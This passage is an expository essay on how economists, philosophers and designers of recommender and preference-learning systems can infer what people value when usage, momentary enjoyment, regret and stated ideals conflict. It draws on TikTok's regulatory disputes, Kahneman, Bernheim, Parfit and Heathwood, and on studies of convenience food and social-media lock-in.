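# Inferring what people value when use, enjoyment, regret and stated ideals disagree

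## Four measures of what a person values

Evidence about what people value comes from what they choose, how they feel and what they say. Economists infer values from this evidence when they estimate the benefit of a free service. Regulators do so when they ask whether a product harms its users, and software companies do so each time a program picks what to show next. For most goods, the different kinds of evidence roughly agree. Someone who buys walking boots usually likes wearing them, is later glad to have bought them and has no wish to wear them less. With some products, the evidence conflicts because people use them heavily but enjoy them only moderately, regret some of that use and say they would like to use them less. Anyone who wants to serve these people, or to build a machine that does, has to decide which evidence to go by.

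### Exaggerated cues

Many such products work on a principle that biologists first found in animals. From the 1930s, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen showed animals models of things they respond to by instinct, and changed the models one feature at a time. He argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that inborn responses depend on only a few features of an object. Male sticklebacks guarding their territory attacked crude fish models with red undersides far more fiercely than realistic models without the red. The effects of these features also add up, so a stronger feature can make up for a weaker one.

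An experimenter can therefore exaggerate one of these features beyond anything found in nature. Biologists call an altered version of a natural stimulus "supernormal" if it draws a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks, for example, beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck found that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, as Ross-Smith (2009) recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Birds that lay small, pale blue, speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots, according to Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli*.

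It is less clear why the chicks prefer the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a hatchling crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this on a related species and found little support for it. Those chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, which hints that they peck because of a feeding preference, but the results could not rule out an accident of the nervous system. Either way, the rod gives no food, so how often a chick pecks at the rod is a poor guide to what the rod is worth to it.

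Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist, extends the idea by analogy to people's responses to sugary drinks, French fries, television and wars. The analogy gets looser as the list goes on, since nobody is born responding to television as a gull is born pecking at red. But the principle can also work through learning. Ross-Smith describes an effect called peak shift, in which an animal that has learned that one stimulus brings a reward and another does not may respond most strongly to a new stimulus that exaggerates the difference between them.

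A superstimulus product is one that delivers an evolved cue of reward, such as sweetness, novelty or social attention, more strongly than the things the cue used to signal. The term describes how a product attracts use, but not how much good the use does. Many people who buy sweet drinks, for example, are content with them.

The short-video app TikTok is a current example. Its "For You" feed is an endless stream of personalised clips. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender among the features at fault under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. In the Commission's view, constantly rewarding users with new content shifts them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker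 (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

The Commission also complained in February that TikTok had disregarded how often users open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission treats these figures as signs of compulsive use, though a company could treat them as signs that people like its product. The Commission issued a further preliminary finding in November. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences". TikTok disputes this finding too. The disagreement is partly about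 which evidence of users' wishes should determine what the feed recommends.

### Who takes each measure, and when

*Uptake* is what people do with a product, such as buying it, opening it, spending time on it and coming back to it. The seller or platform records it, usually automatically and during use, without asking the person anything. It shows what the person chose, given the price and the alternatives available at that moment. Companies have this data for every user at almost no cost, which largely explains why the measure is popular.

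*Momentary enjoyment* is how good an experience feels while it is happening. Only the person can report it, typically when a researcher prompts them on their phone with a question such as "How do you feel right now?" They can answer well without remembering past experiences or judging how they ought to spend their time.

*Retrospective judgement* is how a person rates an experience or a period of use afterwards, and regret is its negative form. People give this rating in a survey or an in-app pop-up, seconds or months later. The question "Was that worth it?" can mean either "Was the time pleasant overall?" or "Would you rather have done something else with it?" People can remember an evening as pleasant and still regret it because they had to get up at six the next morning.

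*Stated ideal* is what a person says they would like their use of a product to be. They say it when they are not using the product, for example in a questionnaire or while setting a screen-time limit. It concerns how big a part the product should play in their life, in general or from now on, so they don't need to have a particular session in mind.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economics has an older version of this problem, because economists have used the word "utility" with two meanings. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates them. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, inferred from those choices. *Experienced utility* is the pleasure or pain of the outcome, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Twentieth-century economists largely dropped Bentham's meaning because they believed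 that nobody can measure feelings, and that choices already provide all the information, since rational people who care about their feelings will choose whatever feels best.

Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. To show that feelings can be measured, they cite experiments in which people moved a sliding knob to report their pleasure or discomfort throughout a film clip. To show that choices are not enough, they imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and uses either toaster without preference, so the toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

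People with ordinary memories show a milder form of the same thing. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would repeat, 69 percent picked the long one, as did 65 percent in a second run with 37 new people. They were choosing by memory, and the long trial had left the better memory. Half a minute of cold water is very different from a daily habit, and Kahneman and colleagues note that their episodes were short and their subjects passive. Still, the result shows that the claim "people choose what feels best" can be false.

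Three of the four measures have a rough counterpart in this scheme. Uptake is evidence of decision utility. Momentary enjoyment corresponds to what Kahneman and colleagues call *instant utility*, the quality of a single moment. Retrospective judgement corresponds to *remembered utility*, a person's later report of the total pleasure or displeasure in an episode, although regret can also cover what the person missed. The stated ideal has no counterpart. The closest is *predicted utility*, a belief about how an outcome will feel, but a person can correctly predict that an hour of videos tonight will be pleasant and still wish to watch less.

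Kahneman and colleagues also give a rule for adding moments up. Let *u*(*t*) be instant utility at time *t*. The *total utility* of an episode is then the area under the curve:

*U* = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*

The rule follows if three conditions hold: adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, making a moment better never makes the whole worse, and the points on the scale are equal steps, so a given rise over a given time counts the same wherever on the scale it starts. Duration then counts in full, and the order of the moments does not matter. Kahneman and colleagues limit the rule to cases where a separate value judgement has already identified experience as what matters. That judgement depends on one's theory of what is good for a person, and measuring pleasure cannot settle it.

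### A constructed user

This example uses a hypothetical user and invented figures to compare the four measures. The user spends 90 minutes a day on a free short-video app. While watching, the user rates the experience at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 60 for other leisure. At night, the user regrets 50 of the 90 minutes. The user says 40 minutes a day would be ideal.

| Measure | The constructed user | What someone guided by this measure alone would do |
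|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 90 minutes a day | Offer more of the same, and count any change that lifts the 90 as an improvement |
| Momentary enjoyment | 62 while watching, 60 in other leisure | Leave the amount of use roughly alone and look for anything, on the app or off it, that feels better |
| Retrospective judgement | Regrets 50 of the 90 minutes | Find those 50 minutes and replace or improve them |
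| Stated ideal | 40 minutes a day | Help the user stop at 40 minutes, whatever is on the screen |

The case for offering more starts from how the user spends time. The app is free, but day after day the user gives it 90 minutes that could have gone to a book or to sleep. If choices are the only evidence of what a person values, the user must prefer the app to those alternatives.

The enjoyment ratings only barely support that conclusion. If the rating points are equal steps, 90 minutes on the app come to 90 × 62 = 5,580 point-minutes, and 90 minutes of other leisure come to 90 × 60 = 5,400. The user would therefore lose 180 point-minutes a day by replacing the app with other leisure. An 18-minute walk rated at 70, with the other 72 minutes spent on ordinary leisure, would make up the loss. Such a small difference in enjoyment hardly seems to justify an hour and a half a day on the app. Both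 ratings are also averages, so they give little indication of whether the ninetieth minute is as enjoyable as the tenth.

Regret and the stated ideal call for different actions because the user regrets particular minutes but sets an ideal for the total. This is true even though the numbers match here, with 90 minutes of use minus 50 regretted minutes equal to the ideal of 40. If the user regrets those 50 minutes because the clips were dull, a company could remove the regret with better clips, and the user would still spend 50 minutes more than the ideal. A timer that closes the app after 40 minutes would meet the ideal exactly. But if the regretted minutes are the ones in bed each morning, the timer would keep those and cut the clips that the user was glad to have seen in the evening.

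The user's answers can all be correct. A person can enjoy a clip at midnight, know an hour later that sleep would have been better, and do the same thing the next day. Heavy use also doesn't require great pleasure, since the brain can produce a strong pull towards a reward without much pleasure in getting it.

### What a preference-learning system receives

A preference-learning system is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, ratings or statements and acts on the inference. For example, the recommender behind a video feed predicts how a user will respond to each available clip and shows the clips with the best predictions. Which predictions count as best depends on the data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes how platforms draw conclusions about preferences from click rates, dwell time (how long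 someone stays on an item) and engagement, all of which are uptake. Some systems also collect ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up. People usually give these just after the item, so a rating is a retrospective judgement with a very short delay. Developers of chat assistants often use comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers and the system learns to score the chosen answers higher. This too is a quick judgement after the fact, and the person who makes it is often a paid rater and not the eventual user. Developers seldom use data on regret at the end of the day or stated ideals.

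Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. The host means well in both cases and sees the same evidence, an empty bowl. A feed that receives only the constructed user's 90 minutes can't detect regret either, because the record would look the same if the user regretted none of them.

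## Deciding what a right answer would be

A measure can be biased only relative to a standard, so anyone who wants to correct the measures has to settle on a standard first. Suppose someone claims that the constructed user's 90 minutes a day overstate what the app is worth to that user. If the right answer is whatever the user chooses, the 90 minutes are accurate and the regret at night is the distorted measure. But the 90 minutes may be very inaccurate if the right answer is what the user would endorse after thinking it over.

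The economist Bernheim points out that skipping this step leads to circular reasoning. Researchers identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's "true preferences", then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. More records of behaviour don't help, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors.

Four standards have serious defenders: what a person chooses, the sum of what they feel, their own evaluation of their life, and the preferences they hold on reflection. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, also discusses the Objective List Theory, on which things such as knowledge and being a good parent are good for people whether or not they want them. Someone could know the whole list without learning what a particular person values.

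### Choice

Bernheim argues for deferring to people's judgement about their own lives because the life is theirs and nobody else can feel what they feel. Bernheim also argues that choices express this judgement better than survey answers do. A person who is choosing weighs everything that matters to them in order to end up better off, which is also the aim of anyone who has to choose on their behalf, whereas a person answering a question is only choosing what to say. In Bernheim's example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but takes a soda because she has to drive home. A host who relied on her answer about happiness would give her the wine she had decided against.

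Some choices don't deserve this deference. Suppose Norma likes apples more than pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she thinks the yellow box holds bananas, but it holds pears and the red box holds apples. Her choice of box is a mistake, since she would reverse it after looking inside, but her taste in fruit is not. An outsider who thinks people like a thing "too much" is only disagreeing with them about how to live, and Bernheim holds that no economic research has shown that people do.

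A person's well-informed choices can still conflict with one another. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule for such cases. Under this rule, *x* is unambiguously better than *y*, written *x P\* y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available. This must hold in every circumstance that affects the choice but not the value of the options, such as the time at which the person chooses.

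This rule cannot give a policymaker a circular ranking. Suppose *a P\* b*, *b P\* c* and *c P\* a*, and the person must choose one of the three. They can't choose *b* because *a* is available, *c* because *b* is available, or *a* because *c* is available, so no such circle can exist. The rule's drawback is vagueness. If the price someone will accept for an object ranges from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is framed, Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

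The vagueness is greatest where people have a self-control problem, meaning that the use they plan in advance differs from the use they choose in the moment. Many economists side with the plan. Bernheim and Rangel argue that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance, and that patterns of choice can't show whether the plan or the later choice better reflects what they value. Bernheim adds that people tend to regret having worked too hard, and wonders whether economists who always favour the long-run plan are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. He makes an exception for substance addiction, where neurobiological evidence gives a reason to discount some choices.

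Another economist, Robert Sugden, thinks the search for underlying preferences is misguided. His *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* argues that most of this work assumes an "inner rational agent" without any basis in psychology. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) starts instead from the moral value of opportunity and responsibility. Godden, in *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, quotes the central claim that, for each citizen, "more opportunity for that person is better than less". This can hold even if people's preferences are incoherent, and changing one's mind isn't a defect for someone else to repair.

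Sugden's criterion ranks sets of options, though, not what people pick from them. It can support a complaint that the constructed user has no way to limit the feed, but it can't show whether 90 minutes on it is better for the user than 40. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a related objection based on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. It argues that Sugden's proposal is a step in the right direction but takes too little from psychology.

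### The sum of momentary feeling

People live through an experience one moment at a time, so its value to them may seem to lie in those moments. Kahneman's *Objective happiness* (1999) defines happiness over a period as the average of instant utility during it. On this account, the brain continually judges whether the present state is good or bad, and the scale has a natural zero at "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". Asking people about the present also avoids the distortions of memory that appeared in the cold-water experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* reports Kahneman's finding that how long an experience lasts has almost no effect on how people remember it.

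Adding up moments gives strange results over a whole life. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If good days simply add up, enough drab ones must outweigh the fifty years, but Parfit doesn't believe the drab life would be better.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*, defends adding up the value of each year. Nearly everyone would prefer a life twice as long as the fifty-year one if each year were only 5 percent less good. Repeating this change often enough leads to the drab life, through steps that each looked like an improvement. Kahneman's average avoids Parfit's result, but under it an extra year that is pleasant, but less pleasant than the rest, lowers the score.

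Some people also care about things other than how they feel. Parfit recounts that Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria. Kahneman accepts that a purely hedonic idea of instant utility is too narrow. If instant utility has to include the value Freud placed on clear thought, a rating of how pleasant each moment felt will not capture it.

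### A person's evaluation of their life

Kahneman later gave more weight to people's satisfaction with their lives, as they remember and recount them. In a 2018 interview with Amir Mandel, he said that this satisfaction matters much more to people, and that most people "aren't interested in" the happiness he had spent years learning to measure.

Using a person's own evaluation of their life as the standard takes into account how parts of a life affect each other. Someone who spends three exhausting years training as a doctor may feel bad on average from moment to moment and may still judge those years to be among their best. By this standard, that judgement is correct, because the hard hours served something the person cares about. The evaluation is broader than regret about an evening because it covers a life or a large part of it.

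But people can be content with a life that isn't the best one open to them. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and being glad of it all evening. If he had gone to a party instead, he would have been glad of that too. Neither feeling shows which evening was better. To find out, one would have to compare how glad he would have been in each case.

In a more disturbing example from Heathwood, a billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them, along with a pill that will gradually make them want it all. If they accepted, they would end up with far more of what they wanted than if they refused. Heathwood would turn the offer down but still thinks the new life would be better for whoever took it. Those who disagree must care about how people come to be satisfied as well as how satisfied they are.

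The ratings are also hard to interpret. Bernheim notes that people with a colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen for the bowel) report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects they have changed what they mean by the middle of the scale.

### Preferences held on reflection

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated wanting something from wanting to want it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants some other desire to govern what they do. The addict may give in to the craving while still rejecting it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but if the idea is applied to welfare, a want counts for less, or for nothing, when the person rejects it.

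Peter Railton, another philosopher, also required knowledge. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the main passage from his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. He calls the improved person A+. What is good for A is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's position.

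The test uses A+'s advice to A because the improvements that turn A into A+ also make what A+ wants for A+ a poor guide to what A needs. A+ knows everything and so has no use for a second medical opinion, while A may need one badly.

Railton's approach lets people be wrong about their own good without replacing their values with someone else's. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants a puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. He would stop wanting this if he knew, so his present wish does not settle what matters to him. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) explains that Railton hopes to ground such values in natural facts, which don't depend on anybody's opinion.

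### Parfit's addiction case

Parfit devised a thought experiment that sets strong desires against a preference about one's life. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you have to wait more than an hour. You never have to wait, because you will have all the drug you need. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

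Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it adds up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by intensity, and subtracts the frustrated ones. In his example, an addictive drug creates a desire each morning for another injection, which removes the desire without making the person's days more enjoyable. With invented numbers, if the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, each day adds 8 − 3 = 5 to the total, and forty years of addiction (14,600 days) add 73,000. A summative theory would therefore count the addiction as a large benefit, but Parfit expects most people to refuse the drug.

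Parfit shows that ignoring every desire a person would rather not have doesn't solve the problem. People in great pain strongly want the pain to stop, and they would rather not have that desire, since they have it only because they are in pain. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain could not be bad for anyone.

Frankfurt's version is subtler, because people in pain do want their desire for relief to move them to act. But it doesn't clearly help with Parfit's addict. The injection is harmless and going without it hurts, so a sensible addict would endorse taking it each morning but reject the arrangement as a whole, wishing never to have become addicted.

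Parfit therefore counts only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The person would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, would prefer to stop. Parfit leaves out the morning desires because the person has already taken them into account in forming that preference. By this count, the injection makes the person's life worse.

Heathwood doubts that "global" marks a clear boundary. The hope of becoming a philosopher is a large ambition, but it isn't about one's whole life. And an addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, just as they can consider the addiction as a whole, yet Parfit needs "global" to exclude preferences about the injection and include preferences about the addiction.

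A preference about one's whole life can also come from a bad source. Heathwood compares Parfit's addict to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to certain harmless pleasures. The aversion is weaker than the enjoyment, so it is hard to see why it should take priority merely because it covers more of the person's life. Snobbery raises the same difficulty, since someone may say they want to watch fewer videos because people they admire look down on videos. Bernheim observes that survey respondents are tempted to give answers that reflect well on their character and can talk themselves into believing them.

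A defender of reflective preferences can answer that reflection should include learning where a preference came from. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would feel differently if she knew the source of her passion. The same test would rule out many borrowed ideals, but some people know exactly where their strict ideals came from and approve of them. A critic who still objects is disagreeing with those people's values rather than correcting an error in them.

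Railton's idealised advisor, A+, has complete knowledge of every life A could lead, so A+ might have little in common with A and might find A's pleasures childish. A may then have no reason to care what A+ wants. One reply is that A+ has to advise A as A is, with A's tastes and limitations. Railton also holds that a person's good must be something they could find "in some degree compelling or attractive" (quoted in Heathwood 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). A more modest reply is to idealise less. To find out whether 40 minutes is a considered ideal, one can show the constructed user an accurate record of their evenings and ask again, without having to imagine an omniscient version of them.

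### Being moved and being attracted

Heathwood thinks that Parfit's case depends on an ambiguity in the word "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, people desire whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, they desire what appeals to them and what they can look forward to with some enthusiasm. Heathwood illustrates the behavioural sense with the philosopher Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio that is off, but doesn't look forward to doing so and gets nothing out of it. Heathwood holds that only satisfied desires of the genuine-attraction kind make a life better.

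The answer in the addiction case then depends on whether the drug appeals to the addict. If it doesn't, the addict is like Radio Man. The daily desires add nothing to their welfare, and we can explain why the injection doesn't benefit them without mentioning global preferences. If the drug does appeal to them, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits them, even if they wish they didn't have it. A drug that is harmless, plentiful and appealing resembles morning coffee, and Heathwood suspects that the word "addiction" makes readers assume some harm that Parfit's description rules out.

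Heathwood's guide adds that the case may be impossible as Parfit describes it, because it is hard to imagine strongly wanting something, knowing you are getting it, still wanting it, and feeling no pleasure. This objection works if wanting something means being attracted to it, but it is weaker if wanting means only being disposed to act, and Heathwood accepts that some addicts take their drug without any enthusiasm.

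If Heathwood is right, Parfit's case no longer shows that people's preferences about their lives should override their daily desires. It still shows that the strength of an urge is a poor measure of benefit, as both philosophers accept. They disagree about the person who really is attracted to doing something each day and still wishes to stop.

The distinction also counts against some ideals. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes and resisting them for fear of cancer. In the behavioural sense, the smoker gets what they most want at every moment, which is not to smoke. But anyone in that position would call it a bad month. On Heathwood's theory, it was bad because smoking attracted the smoker and abstaining did not. Quitting can still be worth it for the sake of later years. By the same reasoning, if a user wants to limit themselves to 40 minutes of videos purely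 out of duty, fulfilling that wish adds nothing to their welfare, though an extra hour of sleep might.

Heathwood admits that attraction is harder to measure in practice than choice, since people often choose what doesn't appeal to them, but adds that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true.

### What follows for the constructed user

The user chooses 90 minutes in the moment, although 40 are available. If they would choose 40 when fixing the amount a day ahead, neither amount is unambiguously better under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The stated ideal alone does not establish that the user would choose 40 in advance, because it is only a statement, but Bernheim would accept it as evidence for predicting that choice. If the user opens the app each night expecting to stop after ten minutes, the choice to open it rests on a misunderstanding, like Norma's choice of box, and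 deserves less weight.

The sum of feeling favours the 90 minutes on the app over other leisure, but only by 180 point-minutes a day. If the late evenings lower the user's mood the next day by just 0.2 points out of 100, the loss over 15 waking hours (900 minutes) is also 180 point-minutes, which cancels the gain. Read (2024) argues that momentary ratings can serve as a standard for an episode if they capture everything relevant to how it feels and if the episode is independent of others that might accompany it. An evening that cuts into the user's sleep fails the second condition, so the ratings have to include the following day.

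The user's figures do not include an evaluation of their life. Regret over 50 minutes is weak evidence of how they would evaluate it, because people can regret most of their evenings and still be satisfied with the year. The user could spend a month at 90 minutes a day and a month at 40, and then judge both months. Preferences held on reflection favour 40 minutes, provided that the user would still hold that ideal if they knew what they would do with the other 50, and didn't simply adopt it from other people's opinions about videos. On Heathwood's view, the answer depends on how much the later clips still appeal to the user, and on whether evenings without them appeal more.

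These standards agree on more than their defenders' arguments suggest. None of the figures supports taking the app away. The user wants to use it for some time, both in advance and in the moment, enjoys it slightly more than other leisure, and has an ideal amount of use well above zero. Sugden would also object to the user losing an option. A time limit that the user can set and lift is easy to defend too, since it gives them another option and helps them act on their ideal. Nobody needs to defend a dull clip that the user watches only because they expected a better one, and later regrets.

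The dispute is over minutes that the user chooses with full knowledge, enjoys more than the alternative and still regrets. We can't tell from the daily totals whether all 50 regretted minutes are of this kind or hardly any are.

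## Correcting uptake for price, convenience and other people's use

The constructed user's app is free, opens in a second, plays the next clip automatically and is where the user's friends spend their evenings. Any of these could raise use to 90 minutes a day without making the clips more valuable to the user. Even someone who takes choice as the standard has to correct for them, because a choice shows what a person values only relative to the alternatives and the money or effort those would have taken.

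Economists call the inference from choice to value *revealed preference*. Suppose the user opens the app instead of a book. Let *v* be what each option is worth to the user, and *c* everything it costs them in money, time and effort. If the user took the better deal, then

*v*(app) − *c*(app) ≥ *v*(book) − *c*(book)

and therefore

*v*(app) − *v*(book) ≥ *c*(app) − *c*(book)

Suppose starting the book takes effort that the user would pay $2 to avoid, while opening the app takes none. The right-hand side is then −$2, so the user may value the book up to $2 more than the app and still open the app.

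The inference also requires that the user knew about the book, could get it and made a decision about it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five things that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between now and later. The last includes overuse from weak self-control, which correcting for price and convenience does not remove.

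### Money price

Most people would rather own a Ferrari but drive something like a Toyota. Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) points out that this makes sense once price counts as part of the choice. If we ignored price, we would wrongly conclude that these drivers prefer Toyotas. With a free product, ignoring price can make us overestimate how much people value it. They can keep using it until another minute is worth barely more than the alternative, so a large total of time spent may include many minutes of very little value.

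The obvious test is to change the price and see who keeps using the product. Researchers rarely control the price of a platform, so they usually ask people either the most they would pay to have it (*willingness to pay*) or the smallest payment for which they would give it up (*willingness to accept*). The two questions can produce very different answers. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a nationally representative American survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to stop. In experiments with coffee mugs and lottery tickets, people often ask for about twice what they would pay, so a ratio of about twenty is very unusual.

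Sunstein distrusts both figures. People who have always had a service for free may answer "nothing" because the idea of a fee annoys them, and people who name a price for giving it up may not think about what else the money would buy. Sunstein also suspects that some users consider their time on these platforms wasted, and so would pay little for something they use every day. Another reason for doubt is that the median price for quitting was between $88 and $100 for all nine platforms in the survey, even though platforms such as LinkedIn and Snapchat do very different things for their users. No money was at stake, so many respondents may have just picked a round number.

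### Time and effort

*Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (Cutler, Glaeser and Shapiro, 2003) estimates that time made up 57 percent of what food cost an American family in 1965. The family spent $15 a day on food, in 1990 dollars, and 130 minutes cooking and cleaning up, worth perhaps $20 at the average wage for women. Over the next thirty years, deep freezing, vacuum packing, better preservatives and microwave ovens moved much of the cooking into factories. Preparation time halved, which by itself cut the total cost of a calorie by 29 percent.

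Americans used to eat potatoes mostly baked, boiled or mashed, because French fries took a lot of peeling, cutting and frying. Then factories took over the work and shipped the fries frozen. Between 1977 and 1995, potato consumption rose by about 30 percent, and almost all of the increase was in fries and potato chips.

This could have happened without any change in taste. Americans may have always preferred fries, but not enough to spend an hour making them. If so, the old diet understated how much they liked fries, and anyone who compared the two periods would mistake a drop in effort for a change in taste. The modern diet is also a biased measure of taste, because frozen fries now compete with fresh vegetables that somebody still has to wash and cook.

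Cutler and colleagues looked for patterns that would appear if people ate more because food took less time to prepare, but not if their appetites had generally increased. If preparation time was the cause, consumption should have risen most for foods that factories could prepare. Across 13 food groups, calories grew more where farmers received a smaller share of the price, a sign of heavy processing (the correlation was −0.68). People should also have eaten more often, since each meal or snack took less work. Snacks accounted for 90 percent of men's extra calories, while dinners got smaller. Obesity rose most among married women, who had done most of the cooking.

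That last comparison covers only eight groups of people, and the link was much weaker when Cutler and colleagues counted the whole household's cooking time instead of each person's own. Manufacturers were also hiring chemists to make packaged food taste better, so effort was not the only thing that changed. For cost alone to explain the rise in calories, people would have to eat about 0.7 percent more for each 1 percent fall in cost, which Cutler and colleagues consider somewhat high. They suspect that the shorter wait itself matters, because food that is ready now is harder to resist.

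An observer who looked only at money prices could mistake Britain's shift away from home cooking for a change in taste. *The decline of home cooked food* (Griffith, Jin and Lechene, 2022) uses data on 27,193 two-adult households between 1980 and 2000. Relative to non-food goods, the price of cooking ingredients fell by about 30 percent and that of ready-to-eat food by about 20 percent, yet ingredients dropped from 57 to 35 percent of food spending. Over the same period, women's real wages rose by around 40 percent and many more women took jobs, so an hour of cooking cost a household more in lost earnings. The paper shows that this helps to explain the shift even if tastes stayed the same. It assumes that tastes were stable and does not test this, so some dislike of cooking may also have contributed.

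Subtracting convenience makes sense when estimating how much a person likes fries, but not when judging whether having frozen fries in the shops makes them better off, because saved time is a benefit. Cutler and colleagues estimate that Americans saved about 20 minutes a day on food preparation and gained about ten pounds, which 15 minutes of daily walking or jogging would take off. By that estimate, most people were better off, except those who would gladly give up more than 15 minutes a day to lose the weight but never manage to.

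A developer can measure how effort affects an app's use by making the app harder to open. Suppose a ten-second wait before the app opens cuts the hypothetical user's visits from nine a day to five. At the moment of choice, each of the four lost visits was worth less to the user than avoiding the wait. But the wait also gives the user time to reconsider, so the drop may overstate the effect of effort alone.

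### Defaults and availability

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. The standard example, which Healthcare Economist takes from Beshears and colleagues, is the 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan. If an employer enrols new staff automatically, many people in the plan may never have decided to join. With autoplay, a viewer may likewise see the next clip without having done anything.

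A company can measure how much a default matters by assigning it at random. Suppose users watch for 90 minutes a day with autoplay on and 70 with it off. The default then accounts for 20 minutes, but 70 minutes is not necessarily how much people want to watch, because with autoplay off some will stop only because continuing takes a tap. One remedy that Beshears and colleagues list is the active decision, which requires people to choose without a default. For example, an app could ask after every tenth clip whether to continue or close, with equal-sized buttons.

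Differences in availability are easy to mistake for differences in taste when comparing groups. Italians spend about 19 minutes a day longer cooking than Americans do, according to Cutler and colleagues. They may enjoy it more, but they were also less likely to have a microwave, which only 14 percent of Italian households owned, against more than 80 percent of American ones. Ownership also depends partly on taste, since people who love cooking have less reason to buy a microwave. A cleaner test would be to give microwaves to some households at random and see how many went on cooking.

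### Outside options

A person's outside option is what they would do or have if they did not use the product. Uptake shows only that the product beats this alternative. Someone stuck in a hospital bed may watch videos for six hours a day and stop on the day they go home, though the videos are no worse. Researchers can test for this by following the same people as their alternatives change, or by offering them a better alternative and measuring how much they still use the product.

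How much money people want for quitting a platform also depends on their alternatives. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram. They asked during the summer holiday, when students see less of each other, and note that this may have raised the answers. Nearly all the students also had accounts on other platforms, so their price for TikTok measures only what it adds to those platforms. That price would probably be higher if the other platforms closed too.

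### Other people's use

Sunstein describes someone who would pay a good deal to attend a party but would prefer that the host cancel it. If the party goes ahead, they attend because staying home may offend the host or let others form friendships without them. An observer who looks only at attendance will wrongly conclude that they wanted the party to happen.

*How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports a mathematical model, by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Thornton, of how this can happen. In the model, a few "instigators" join a platform early because they gain status from it. Each person who joins leaves those who stay away worse off, until "resistors" who dislike the platform sign up too.

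Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) published their study of this problem in the *American Economic Review*. It separates two values that uptake runs together. Let *u*(1, *X*) be how well off a person is when they use a platform and a fraction *X* of other people do too, and *u*(0, *X*) how well off they are without it while the others carry on. The platform is free, so no price enters the sums. The usual measure is individual surplus, which compares using the platform with being without it while everyone else stays:

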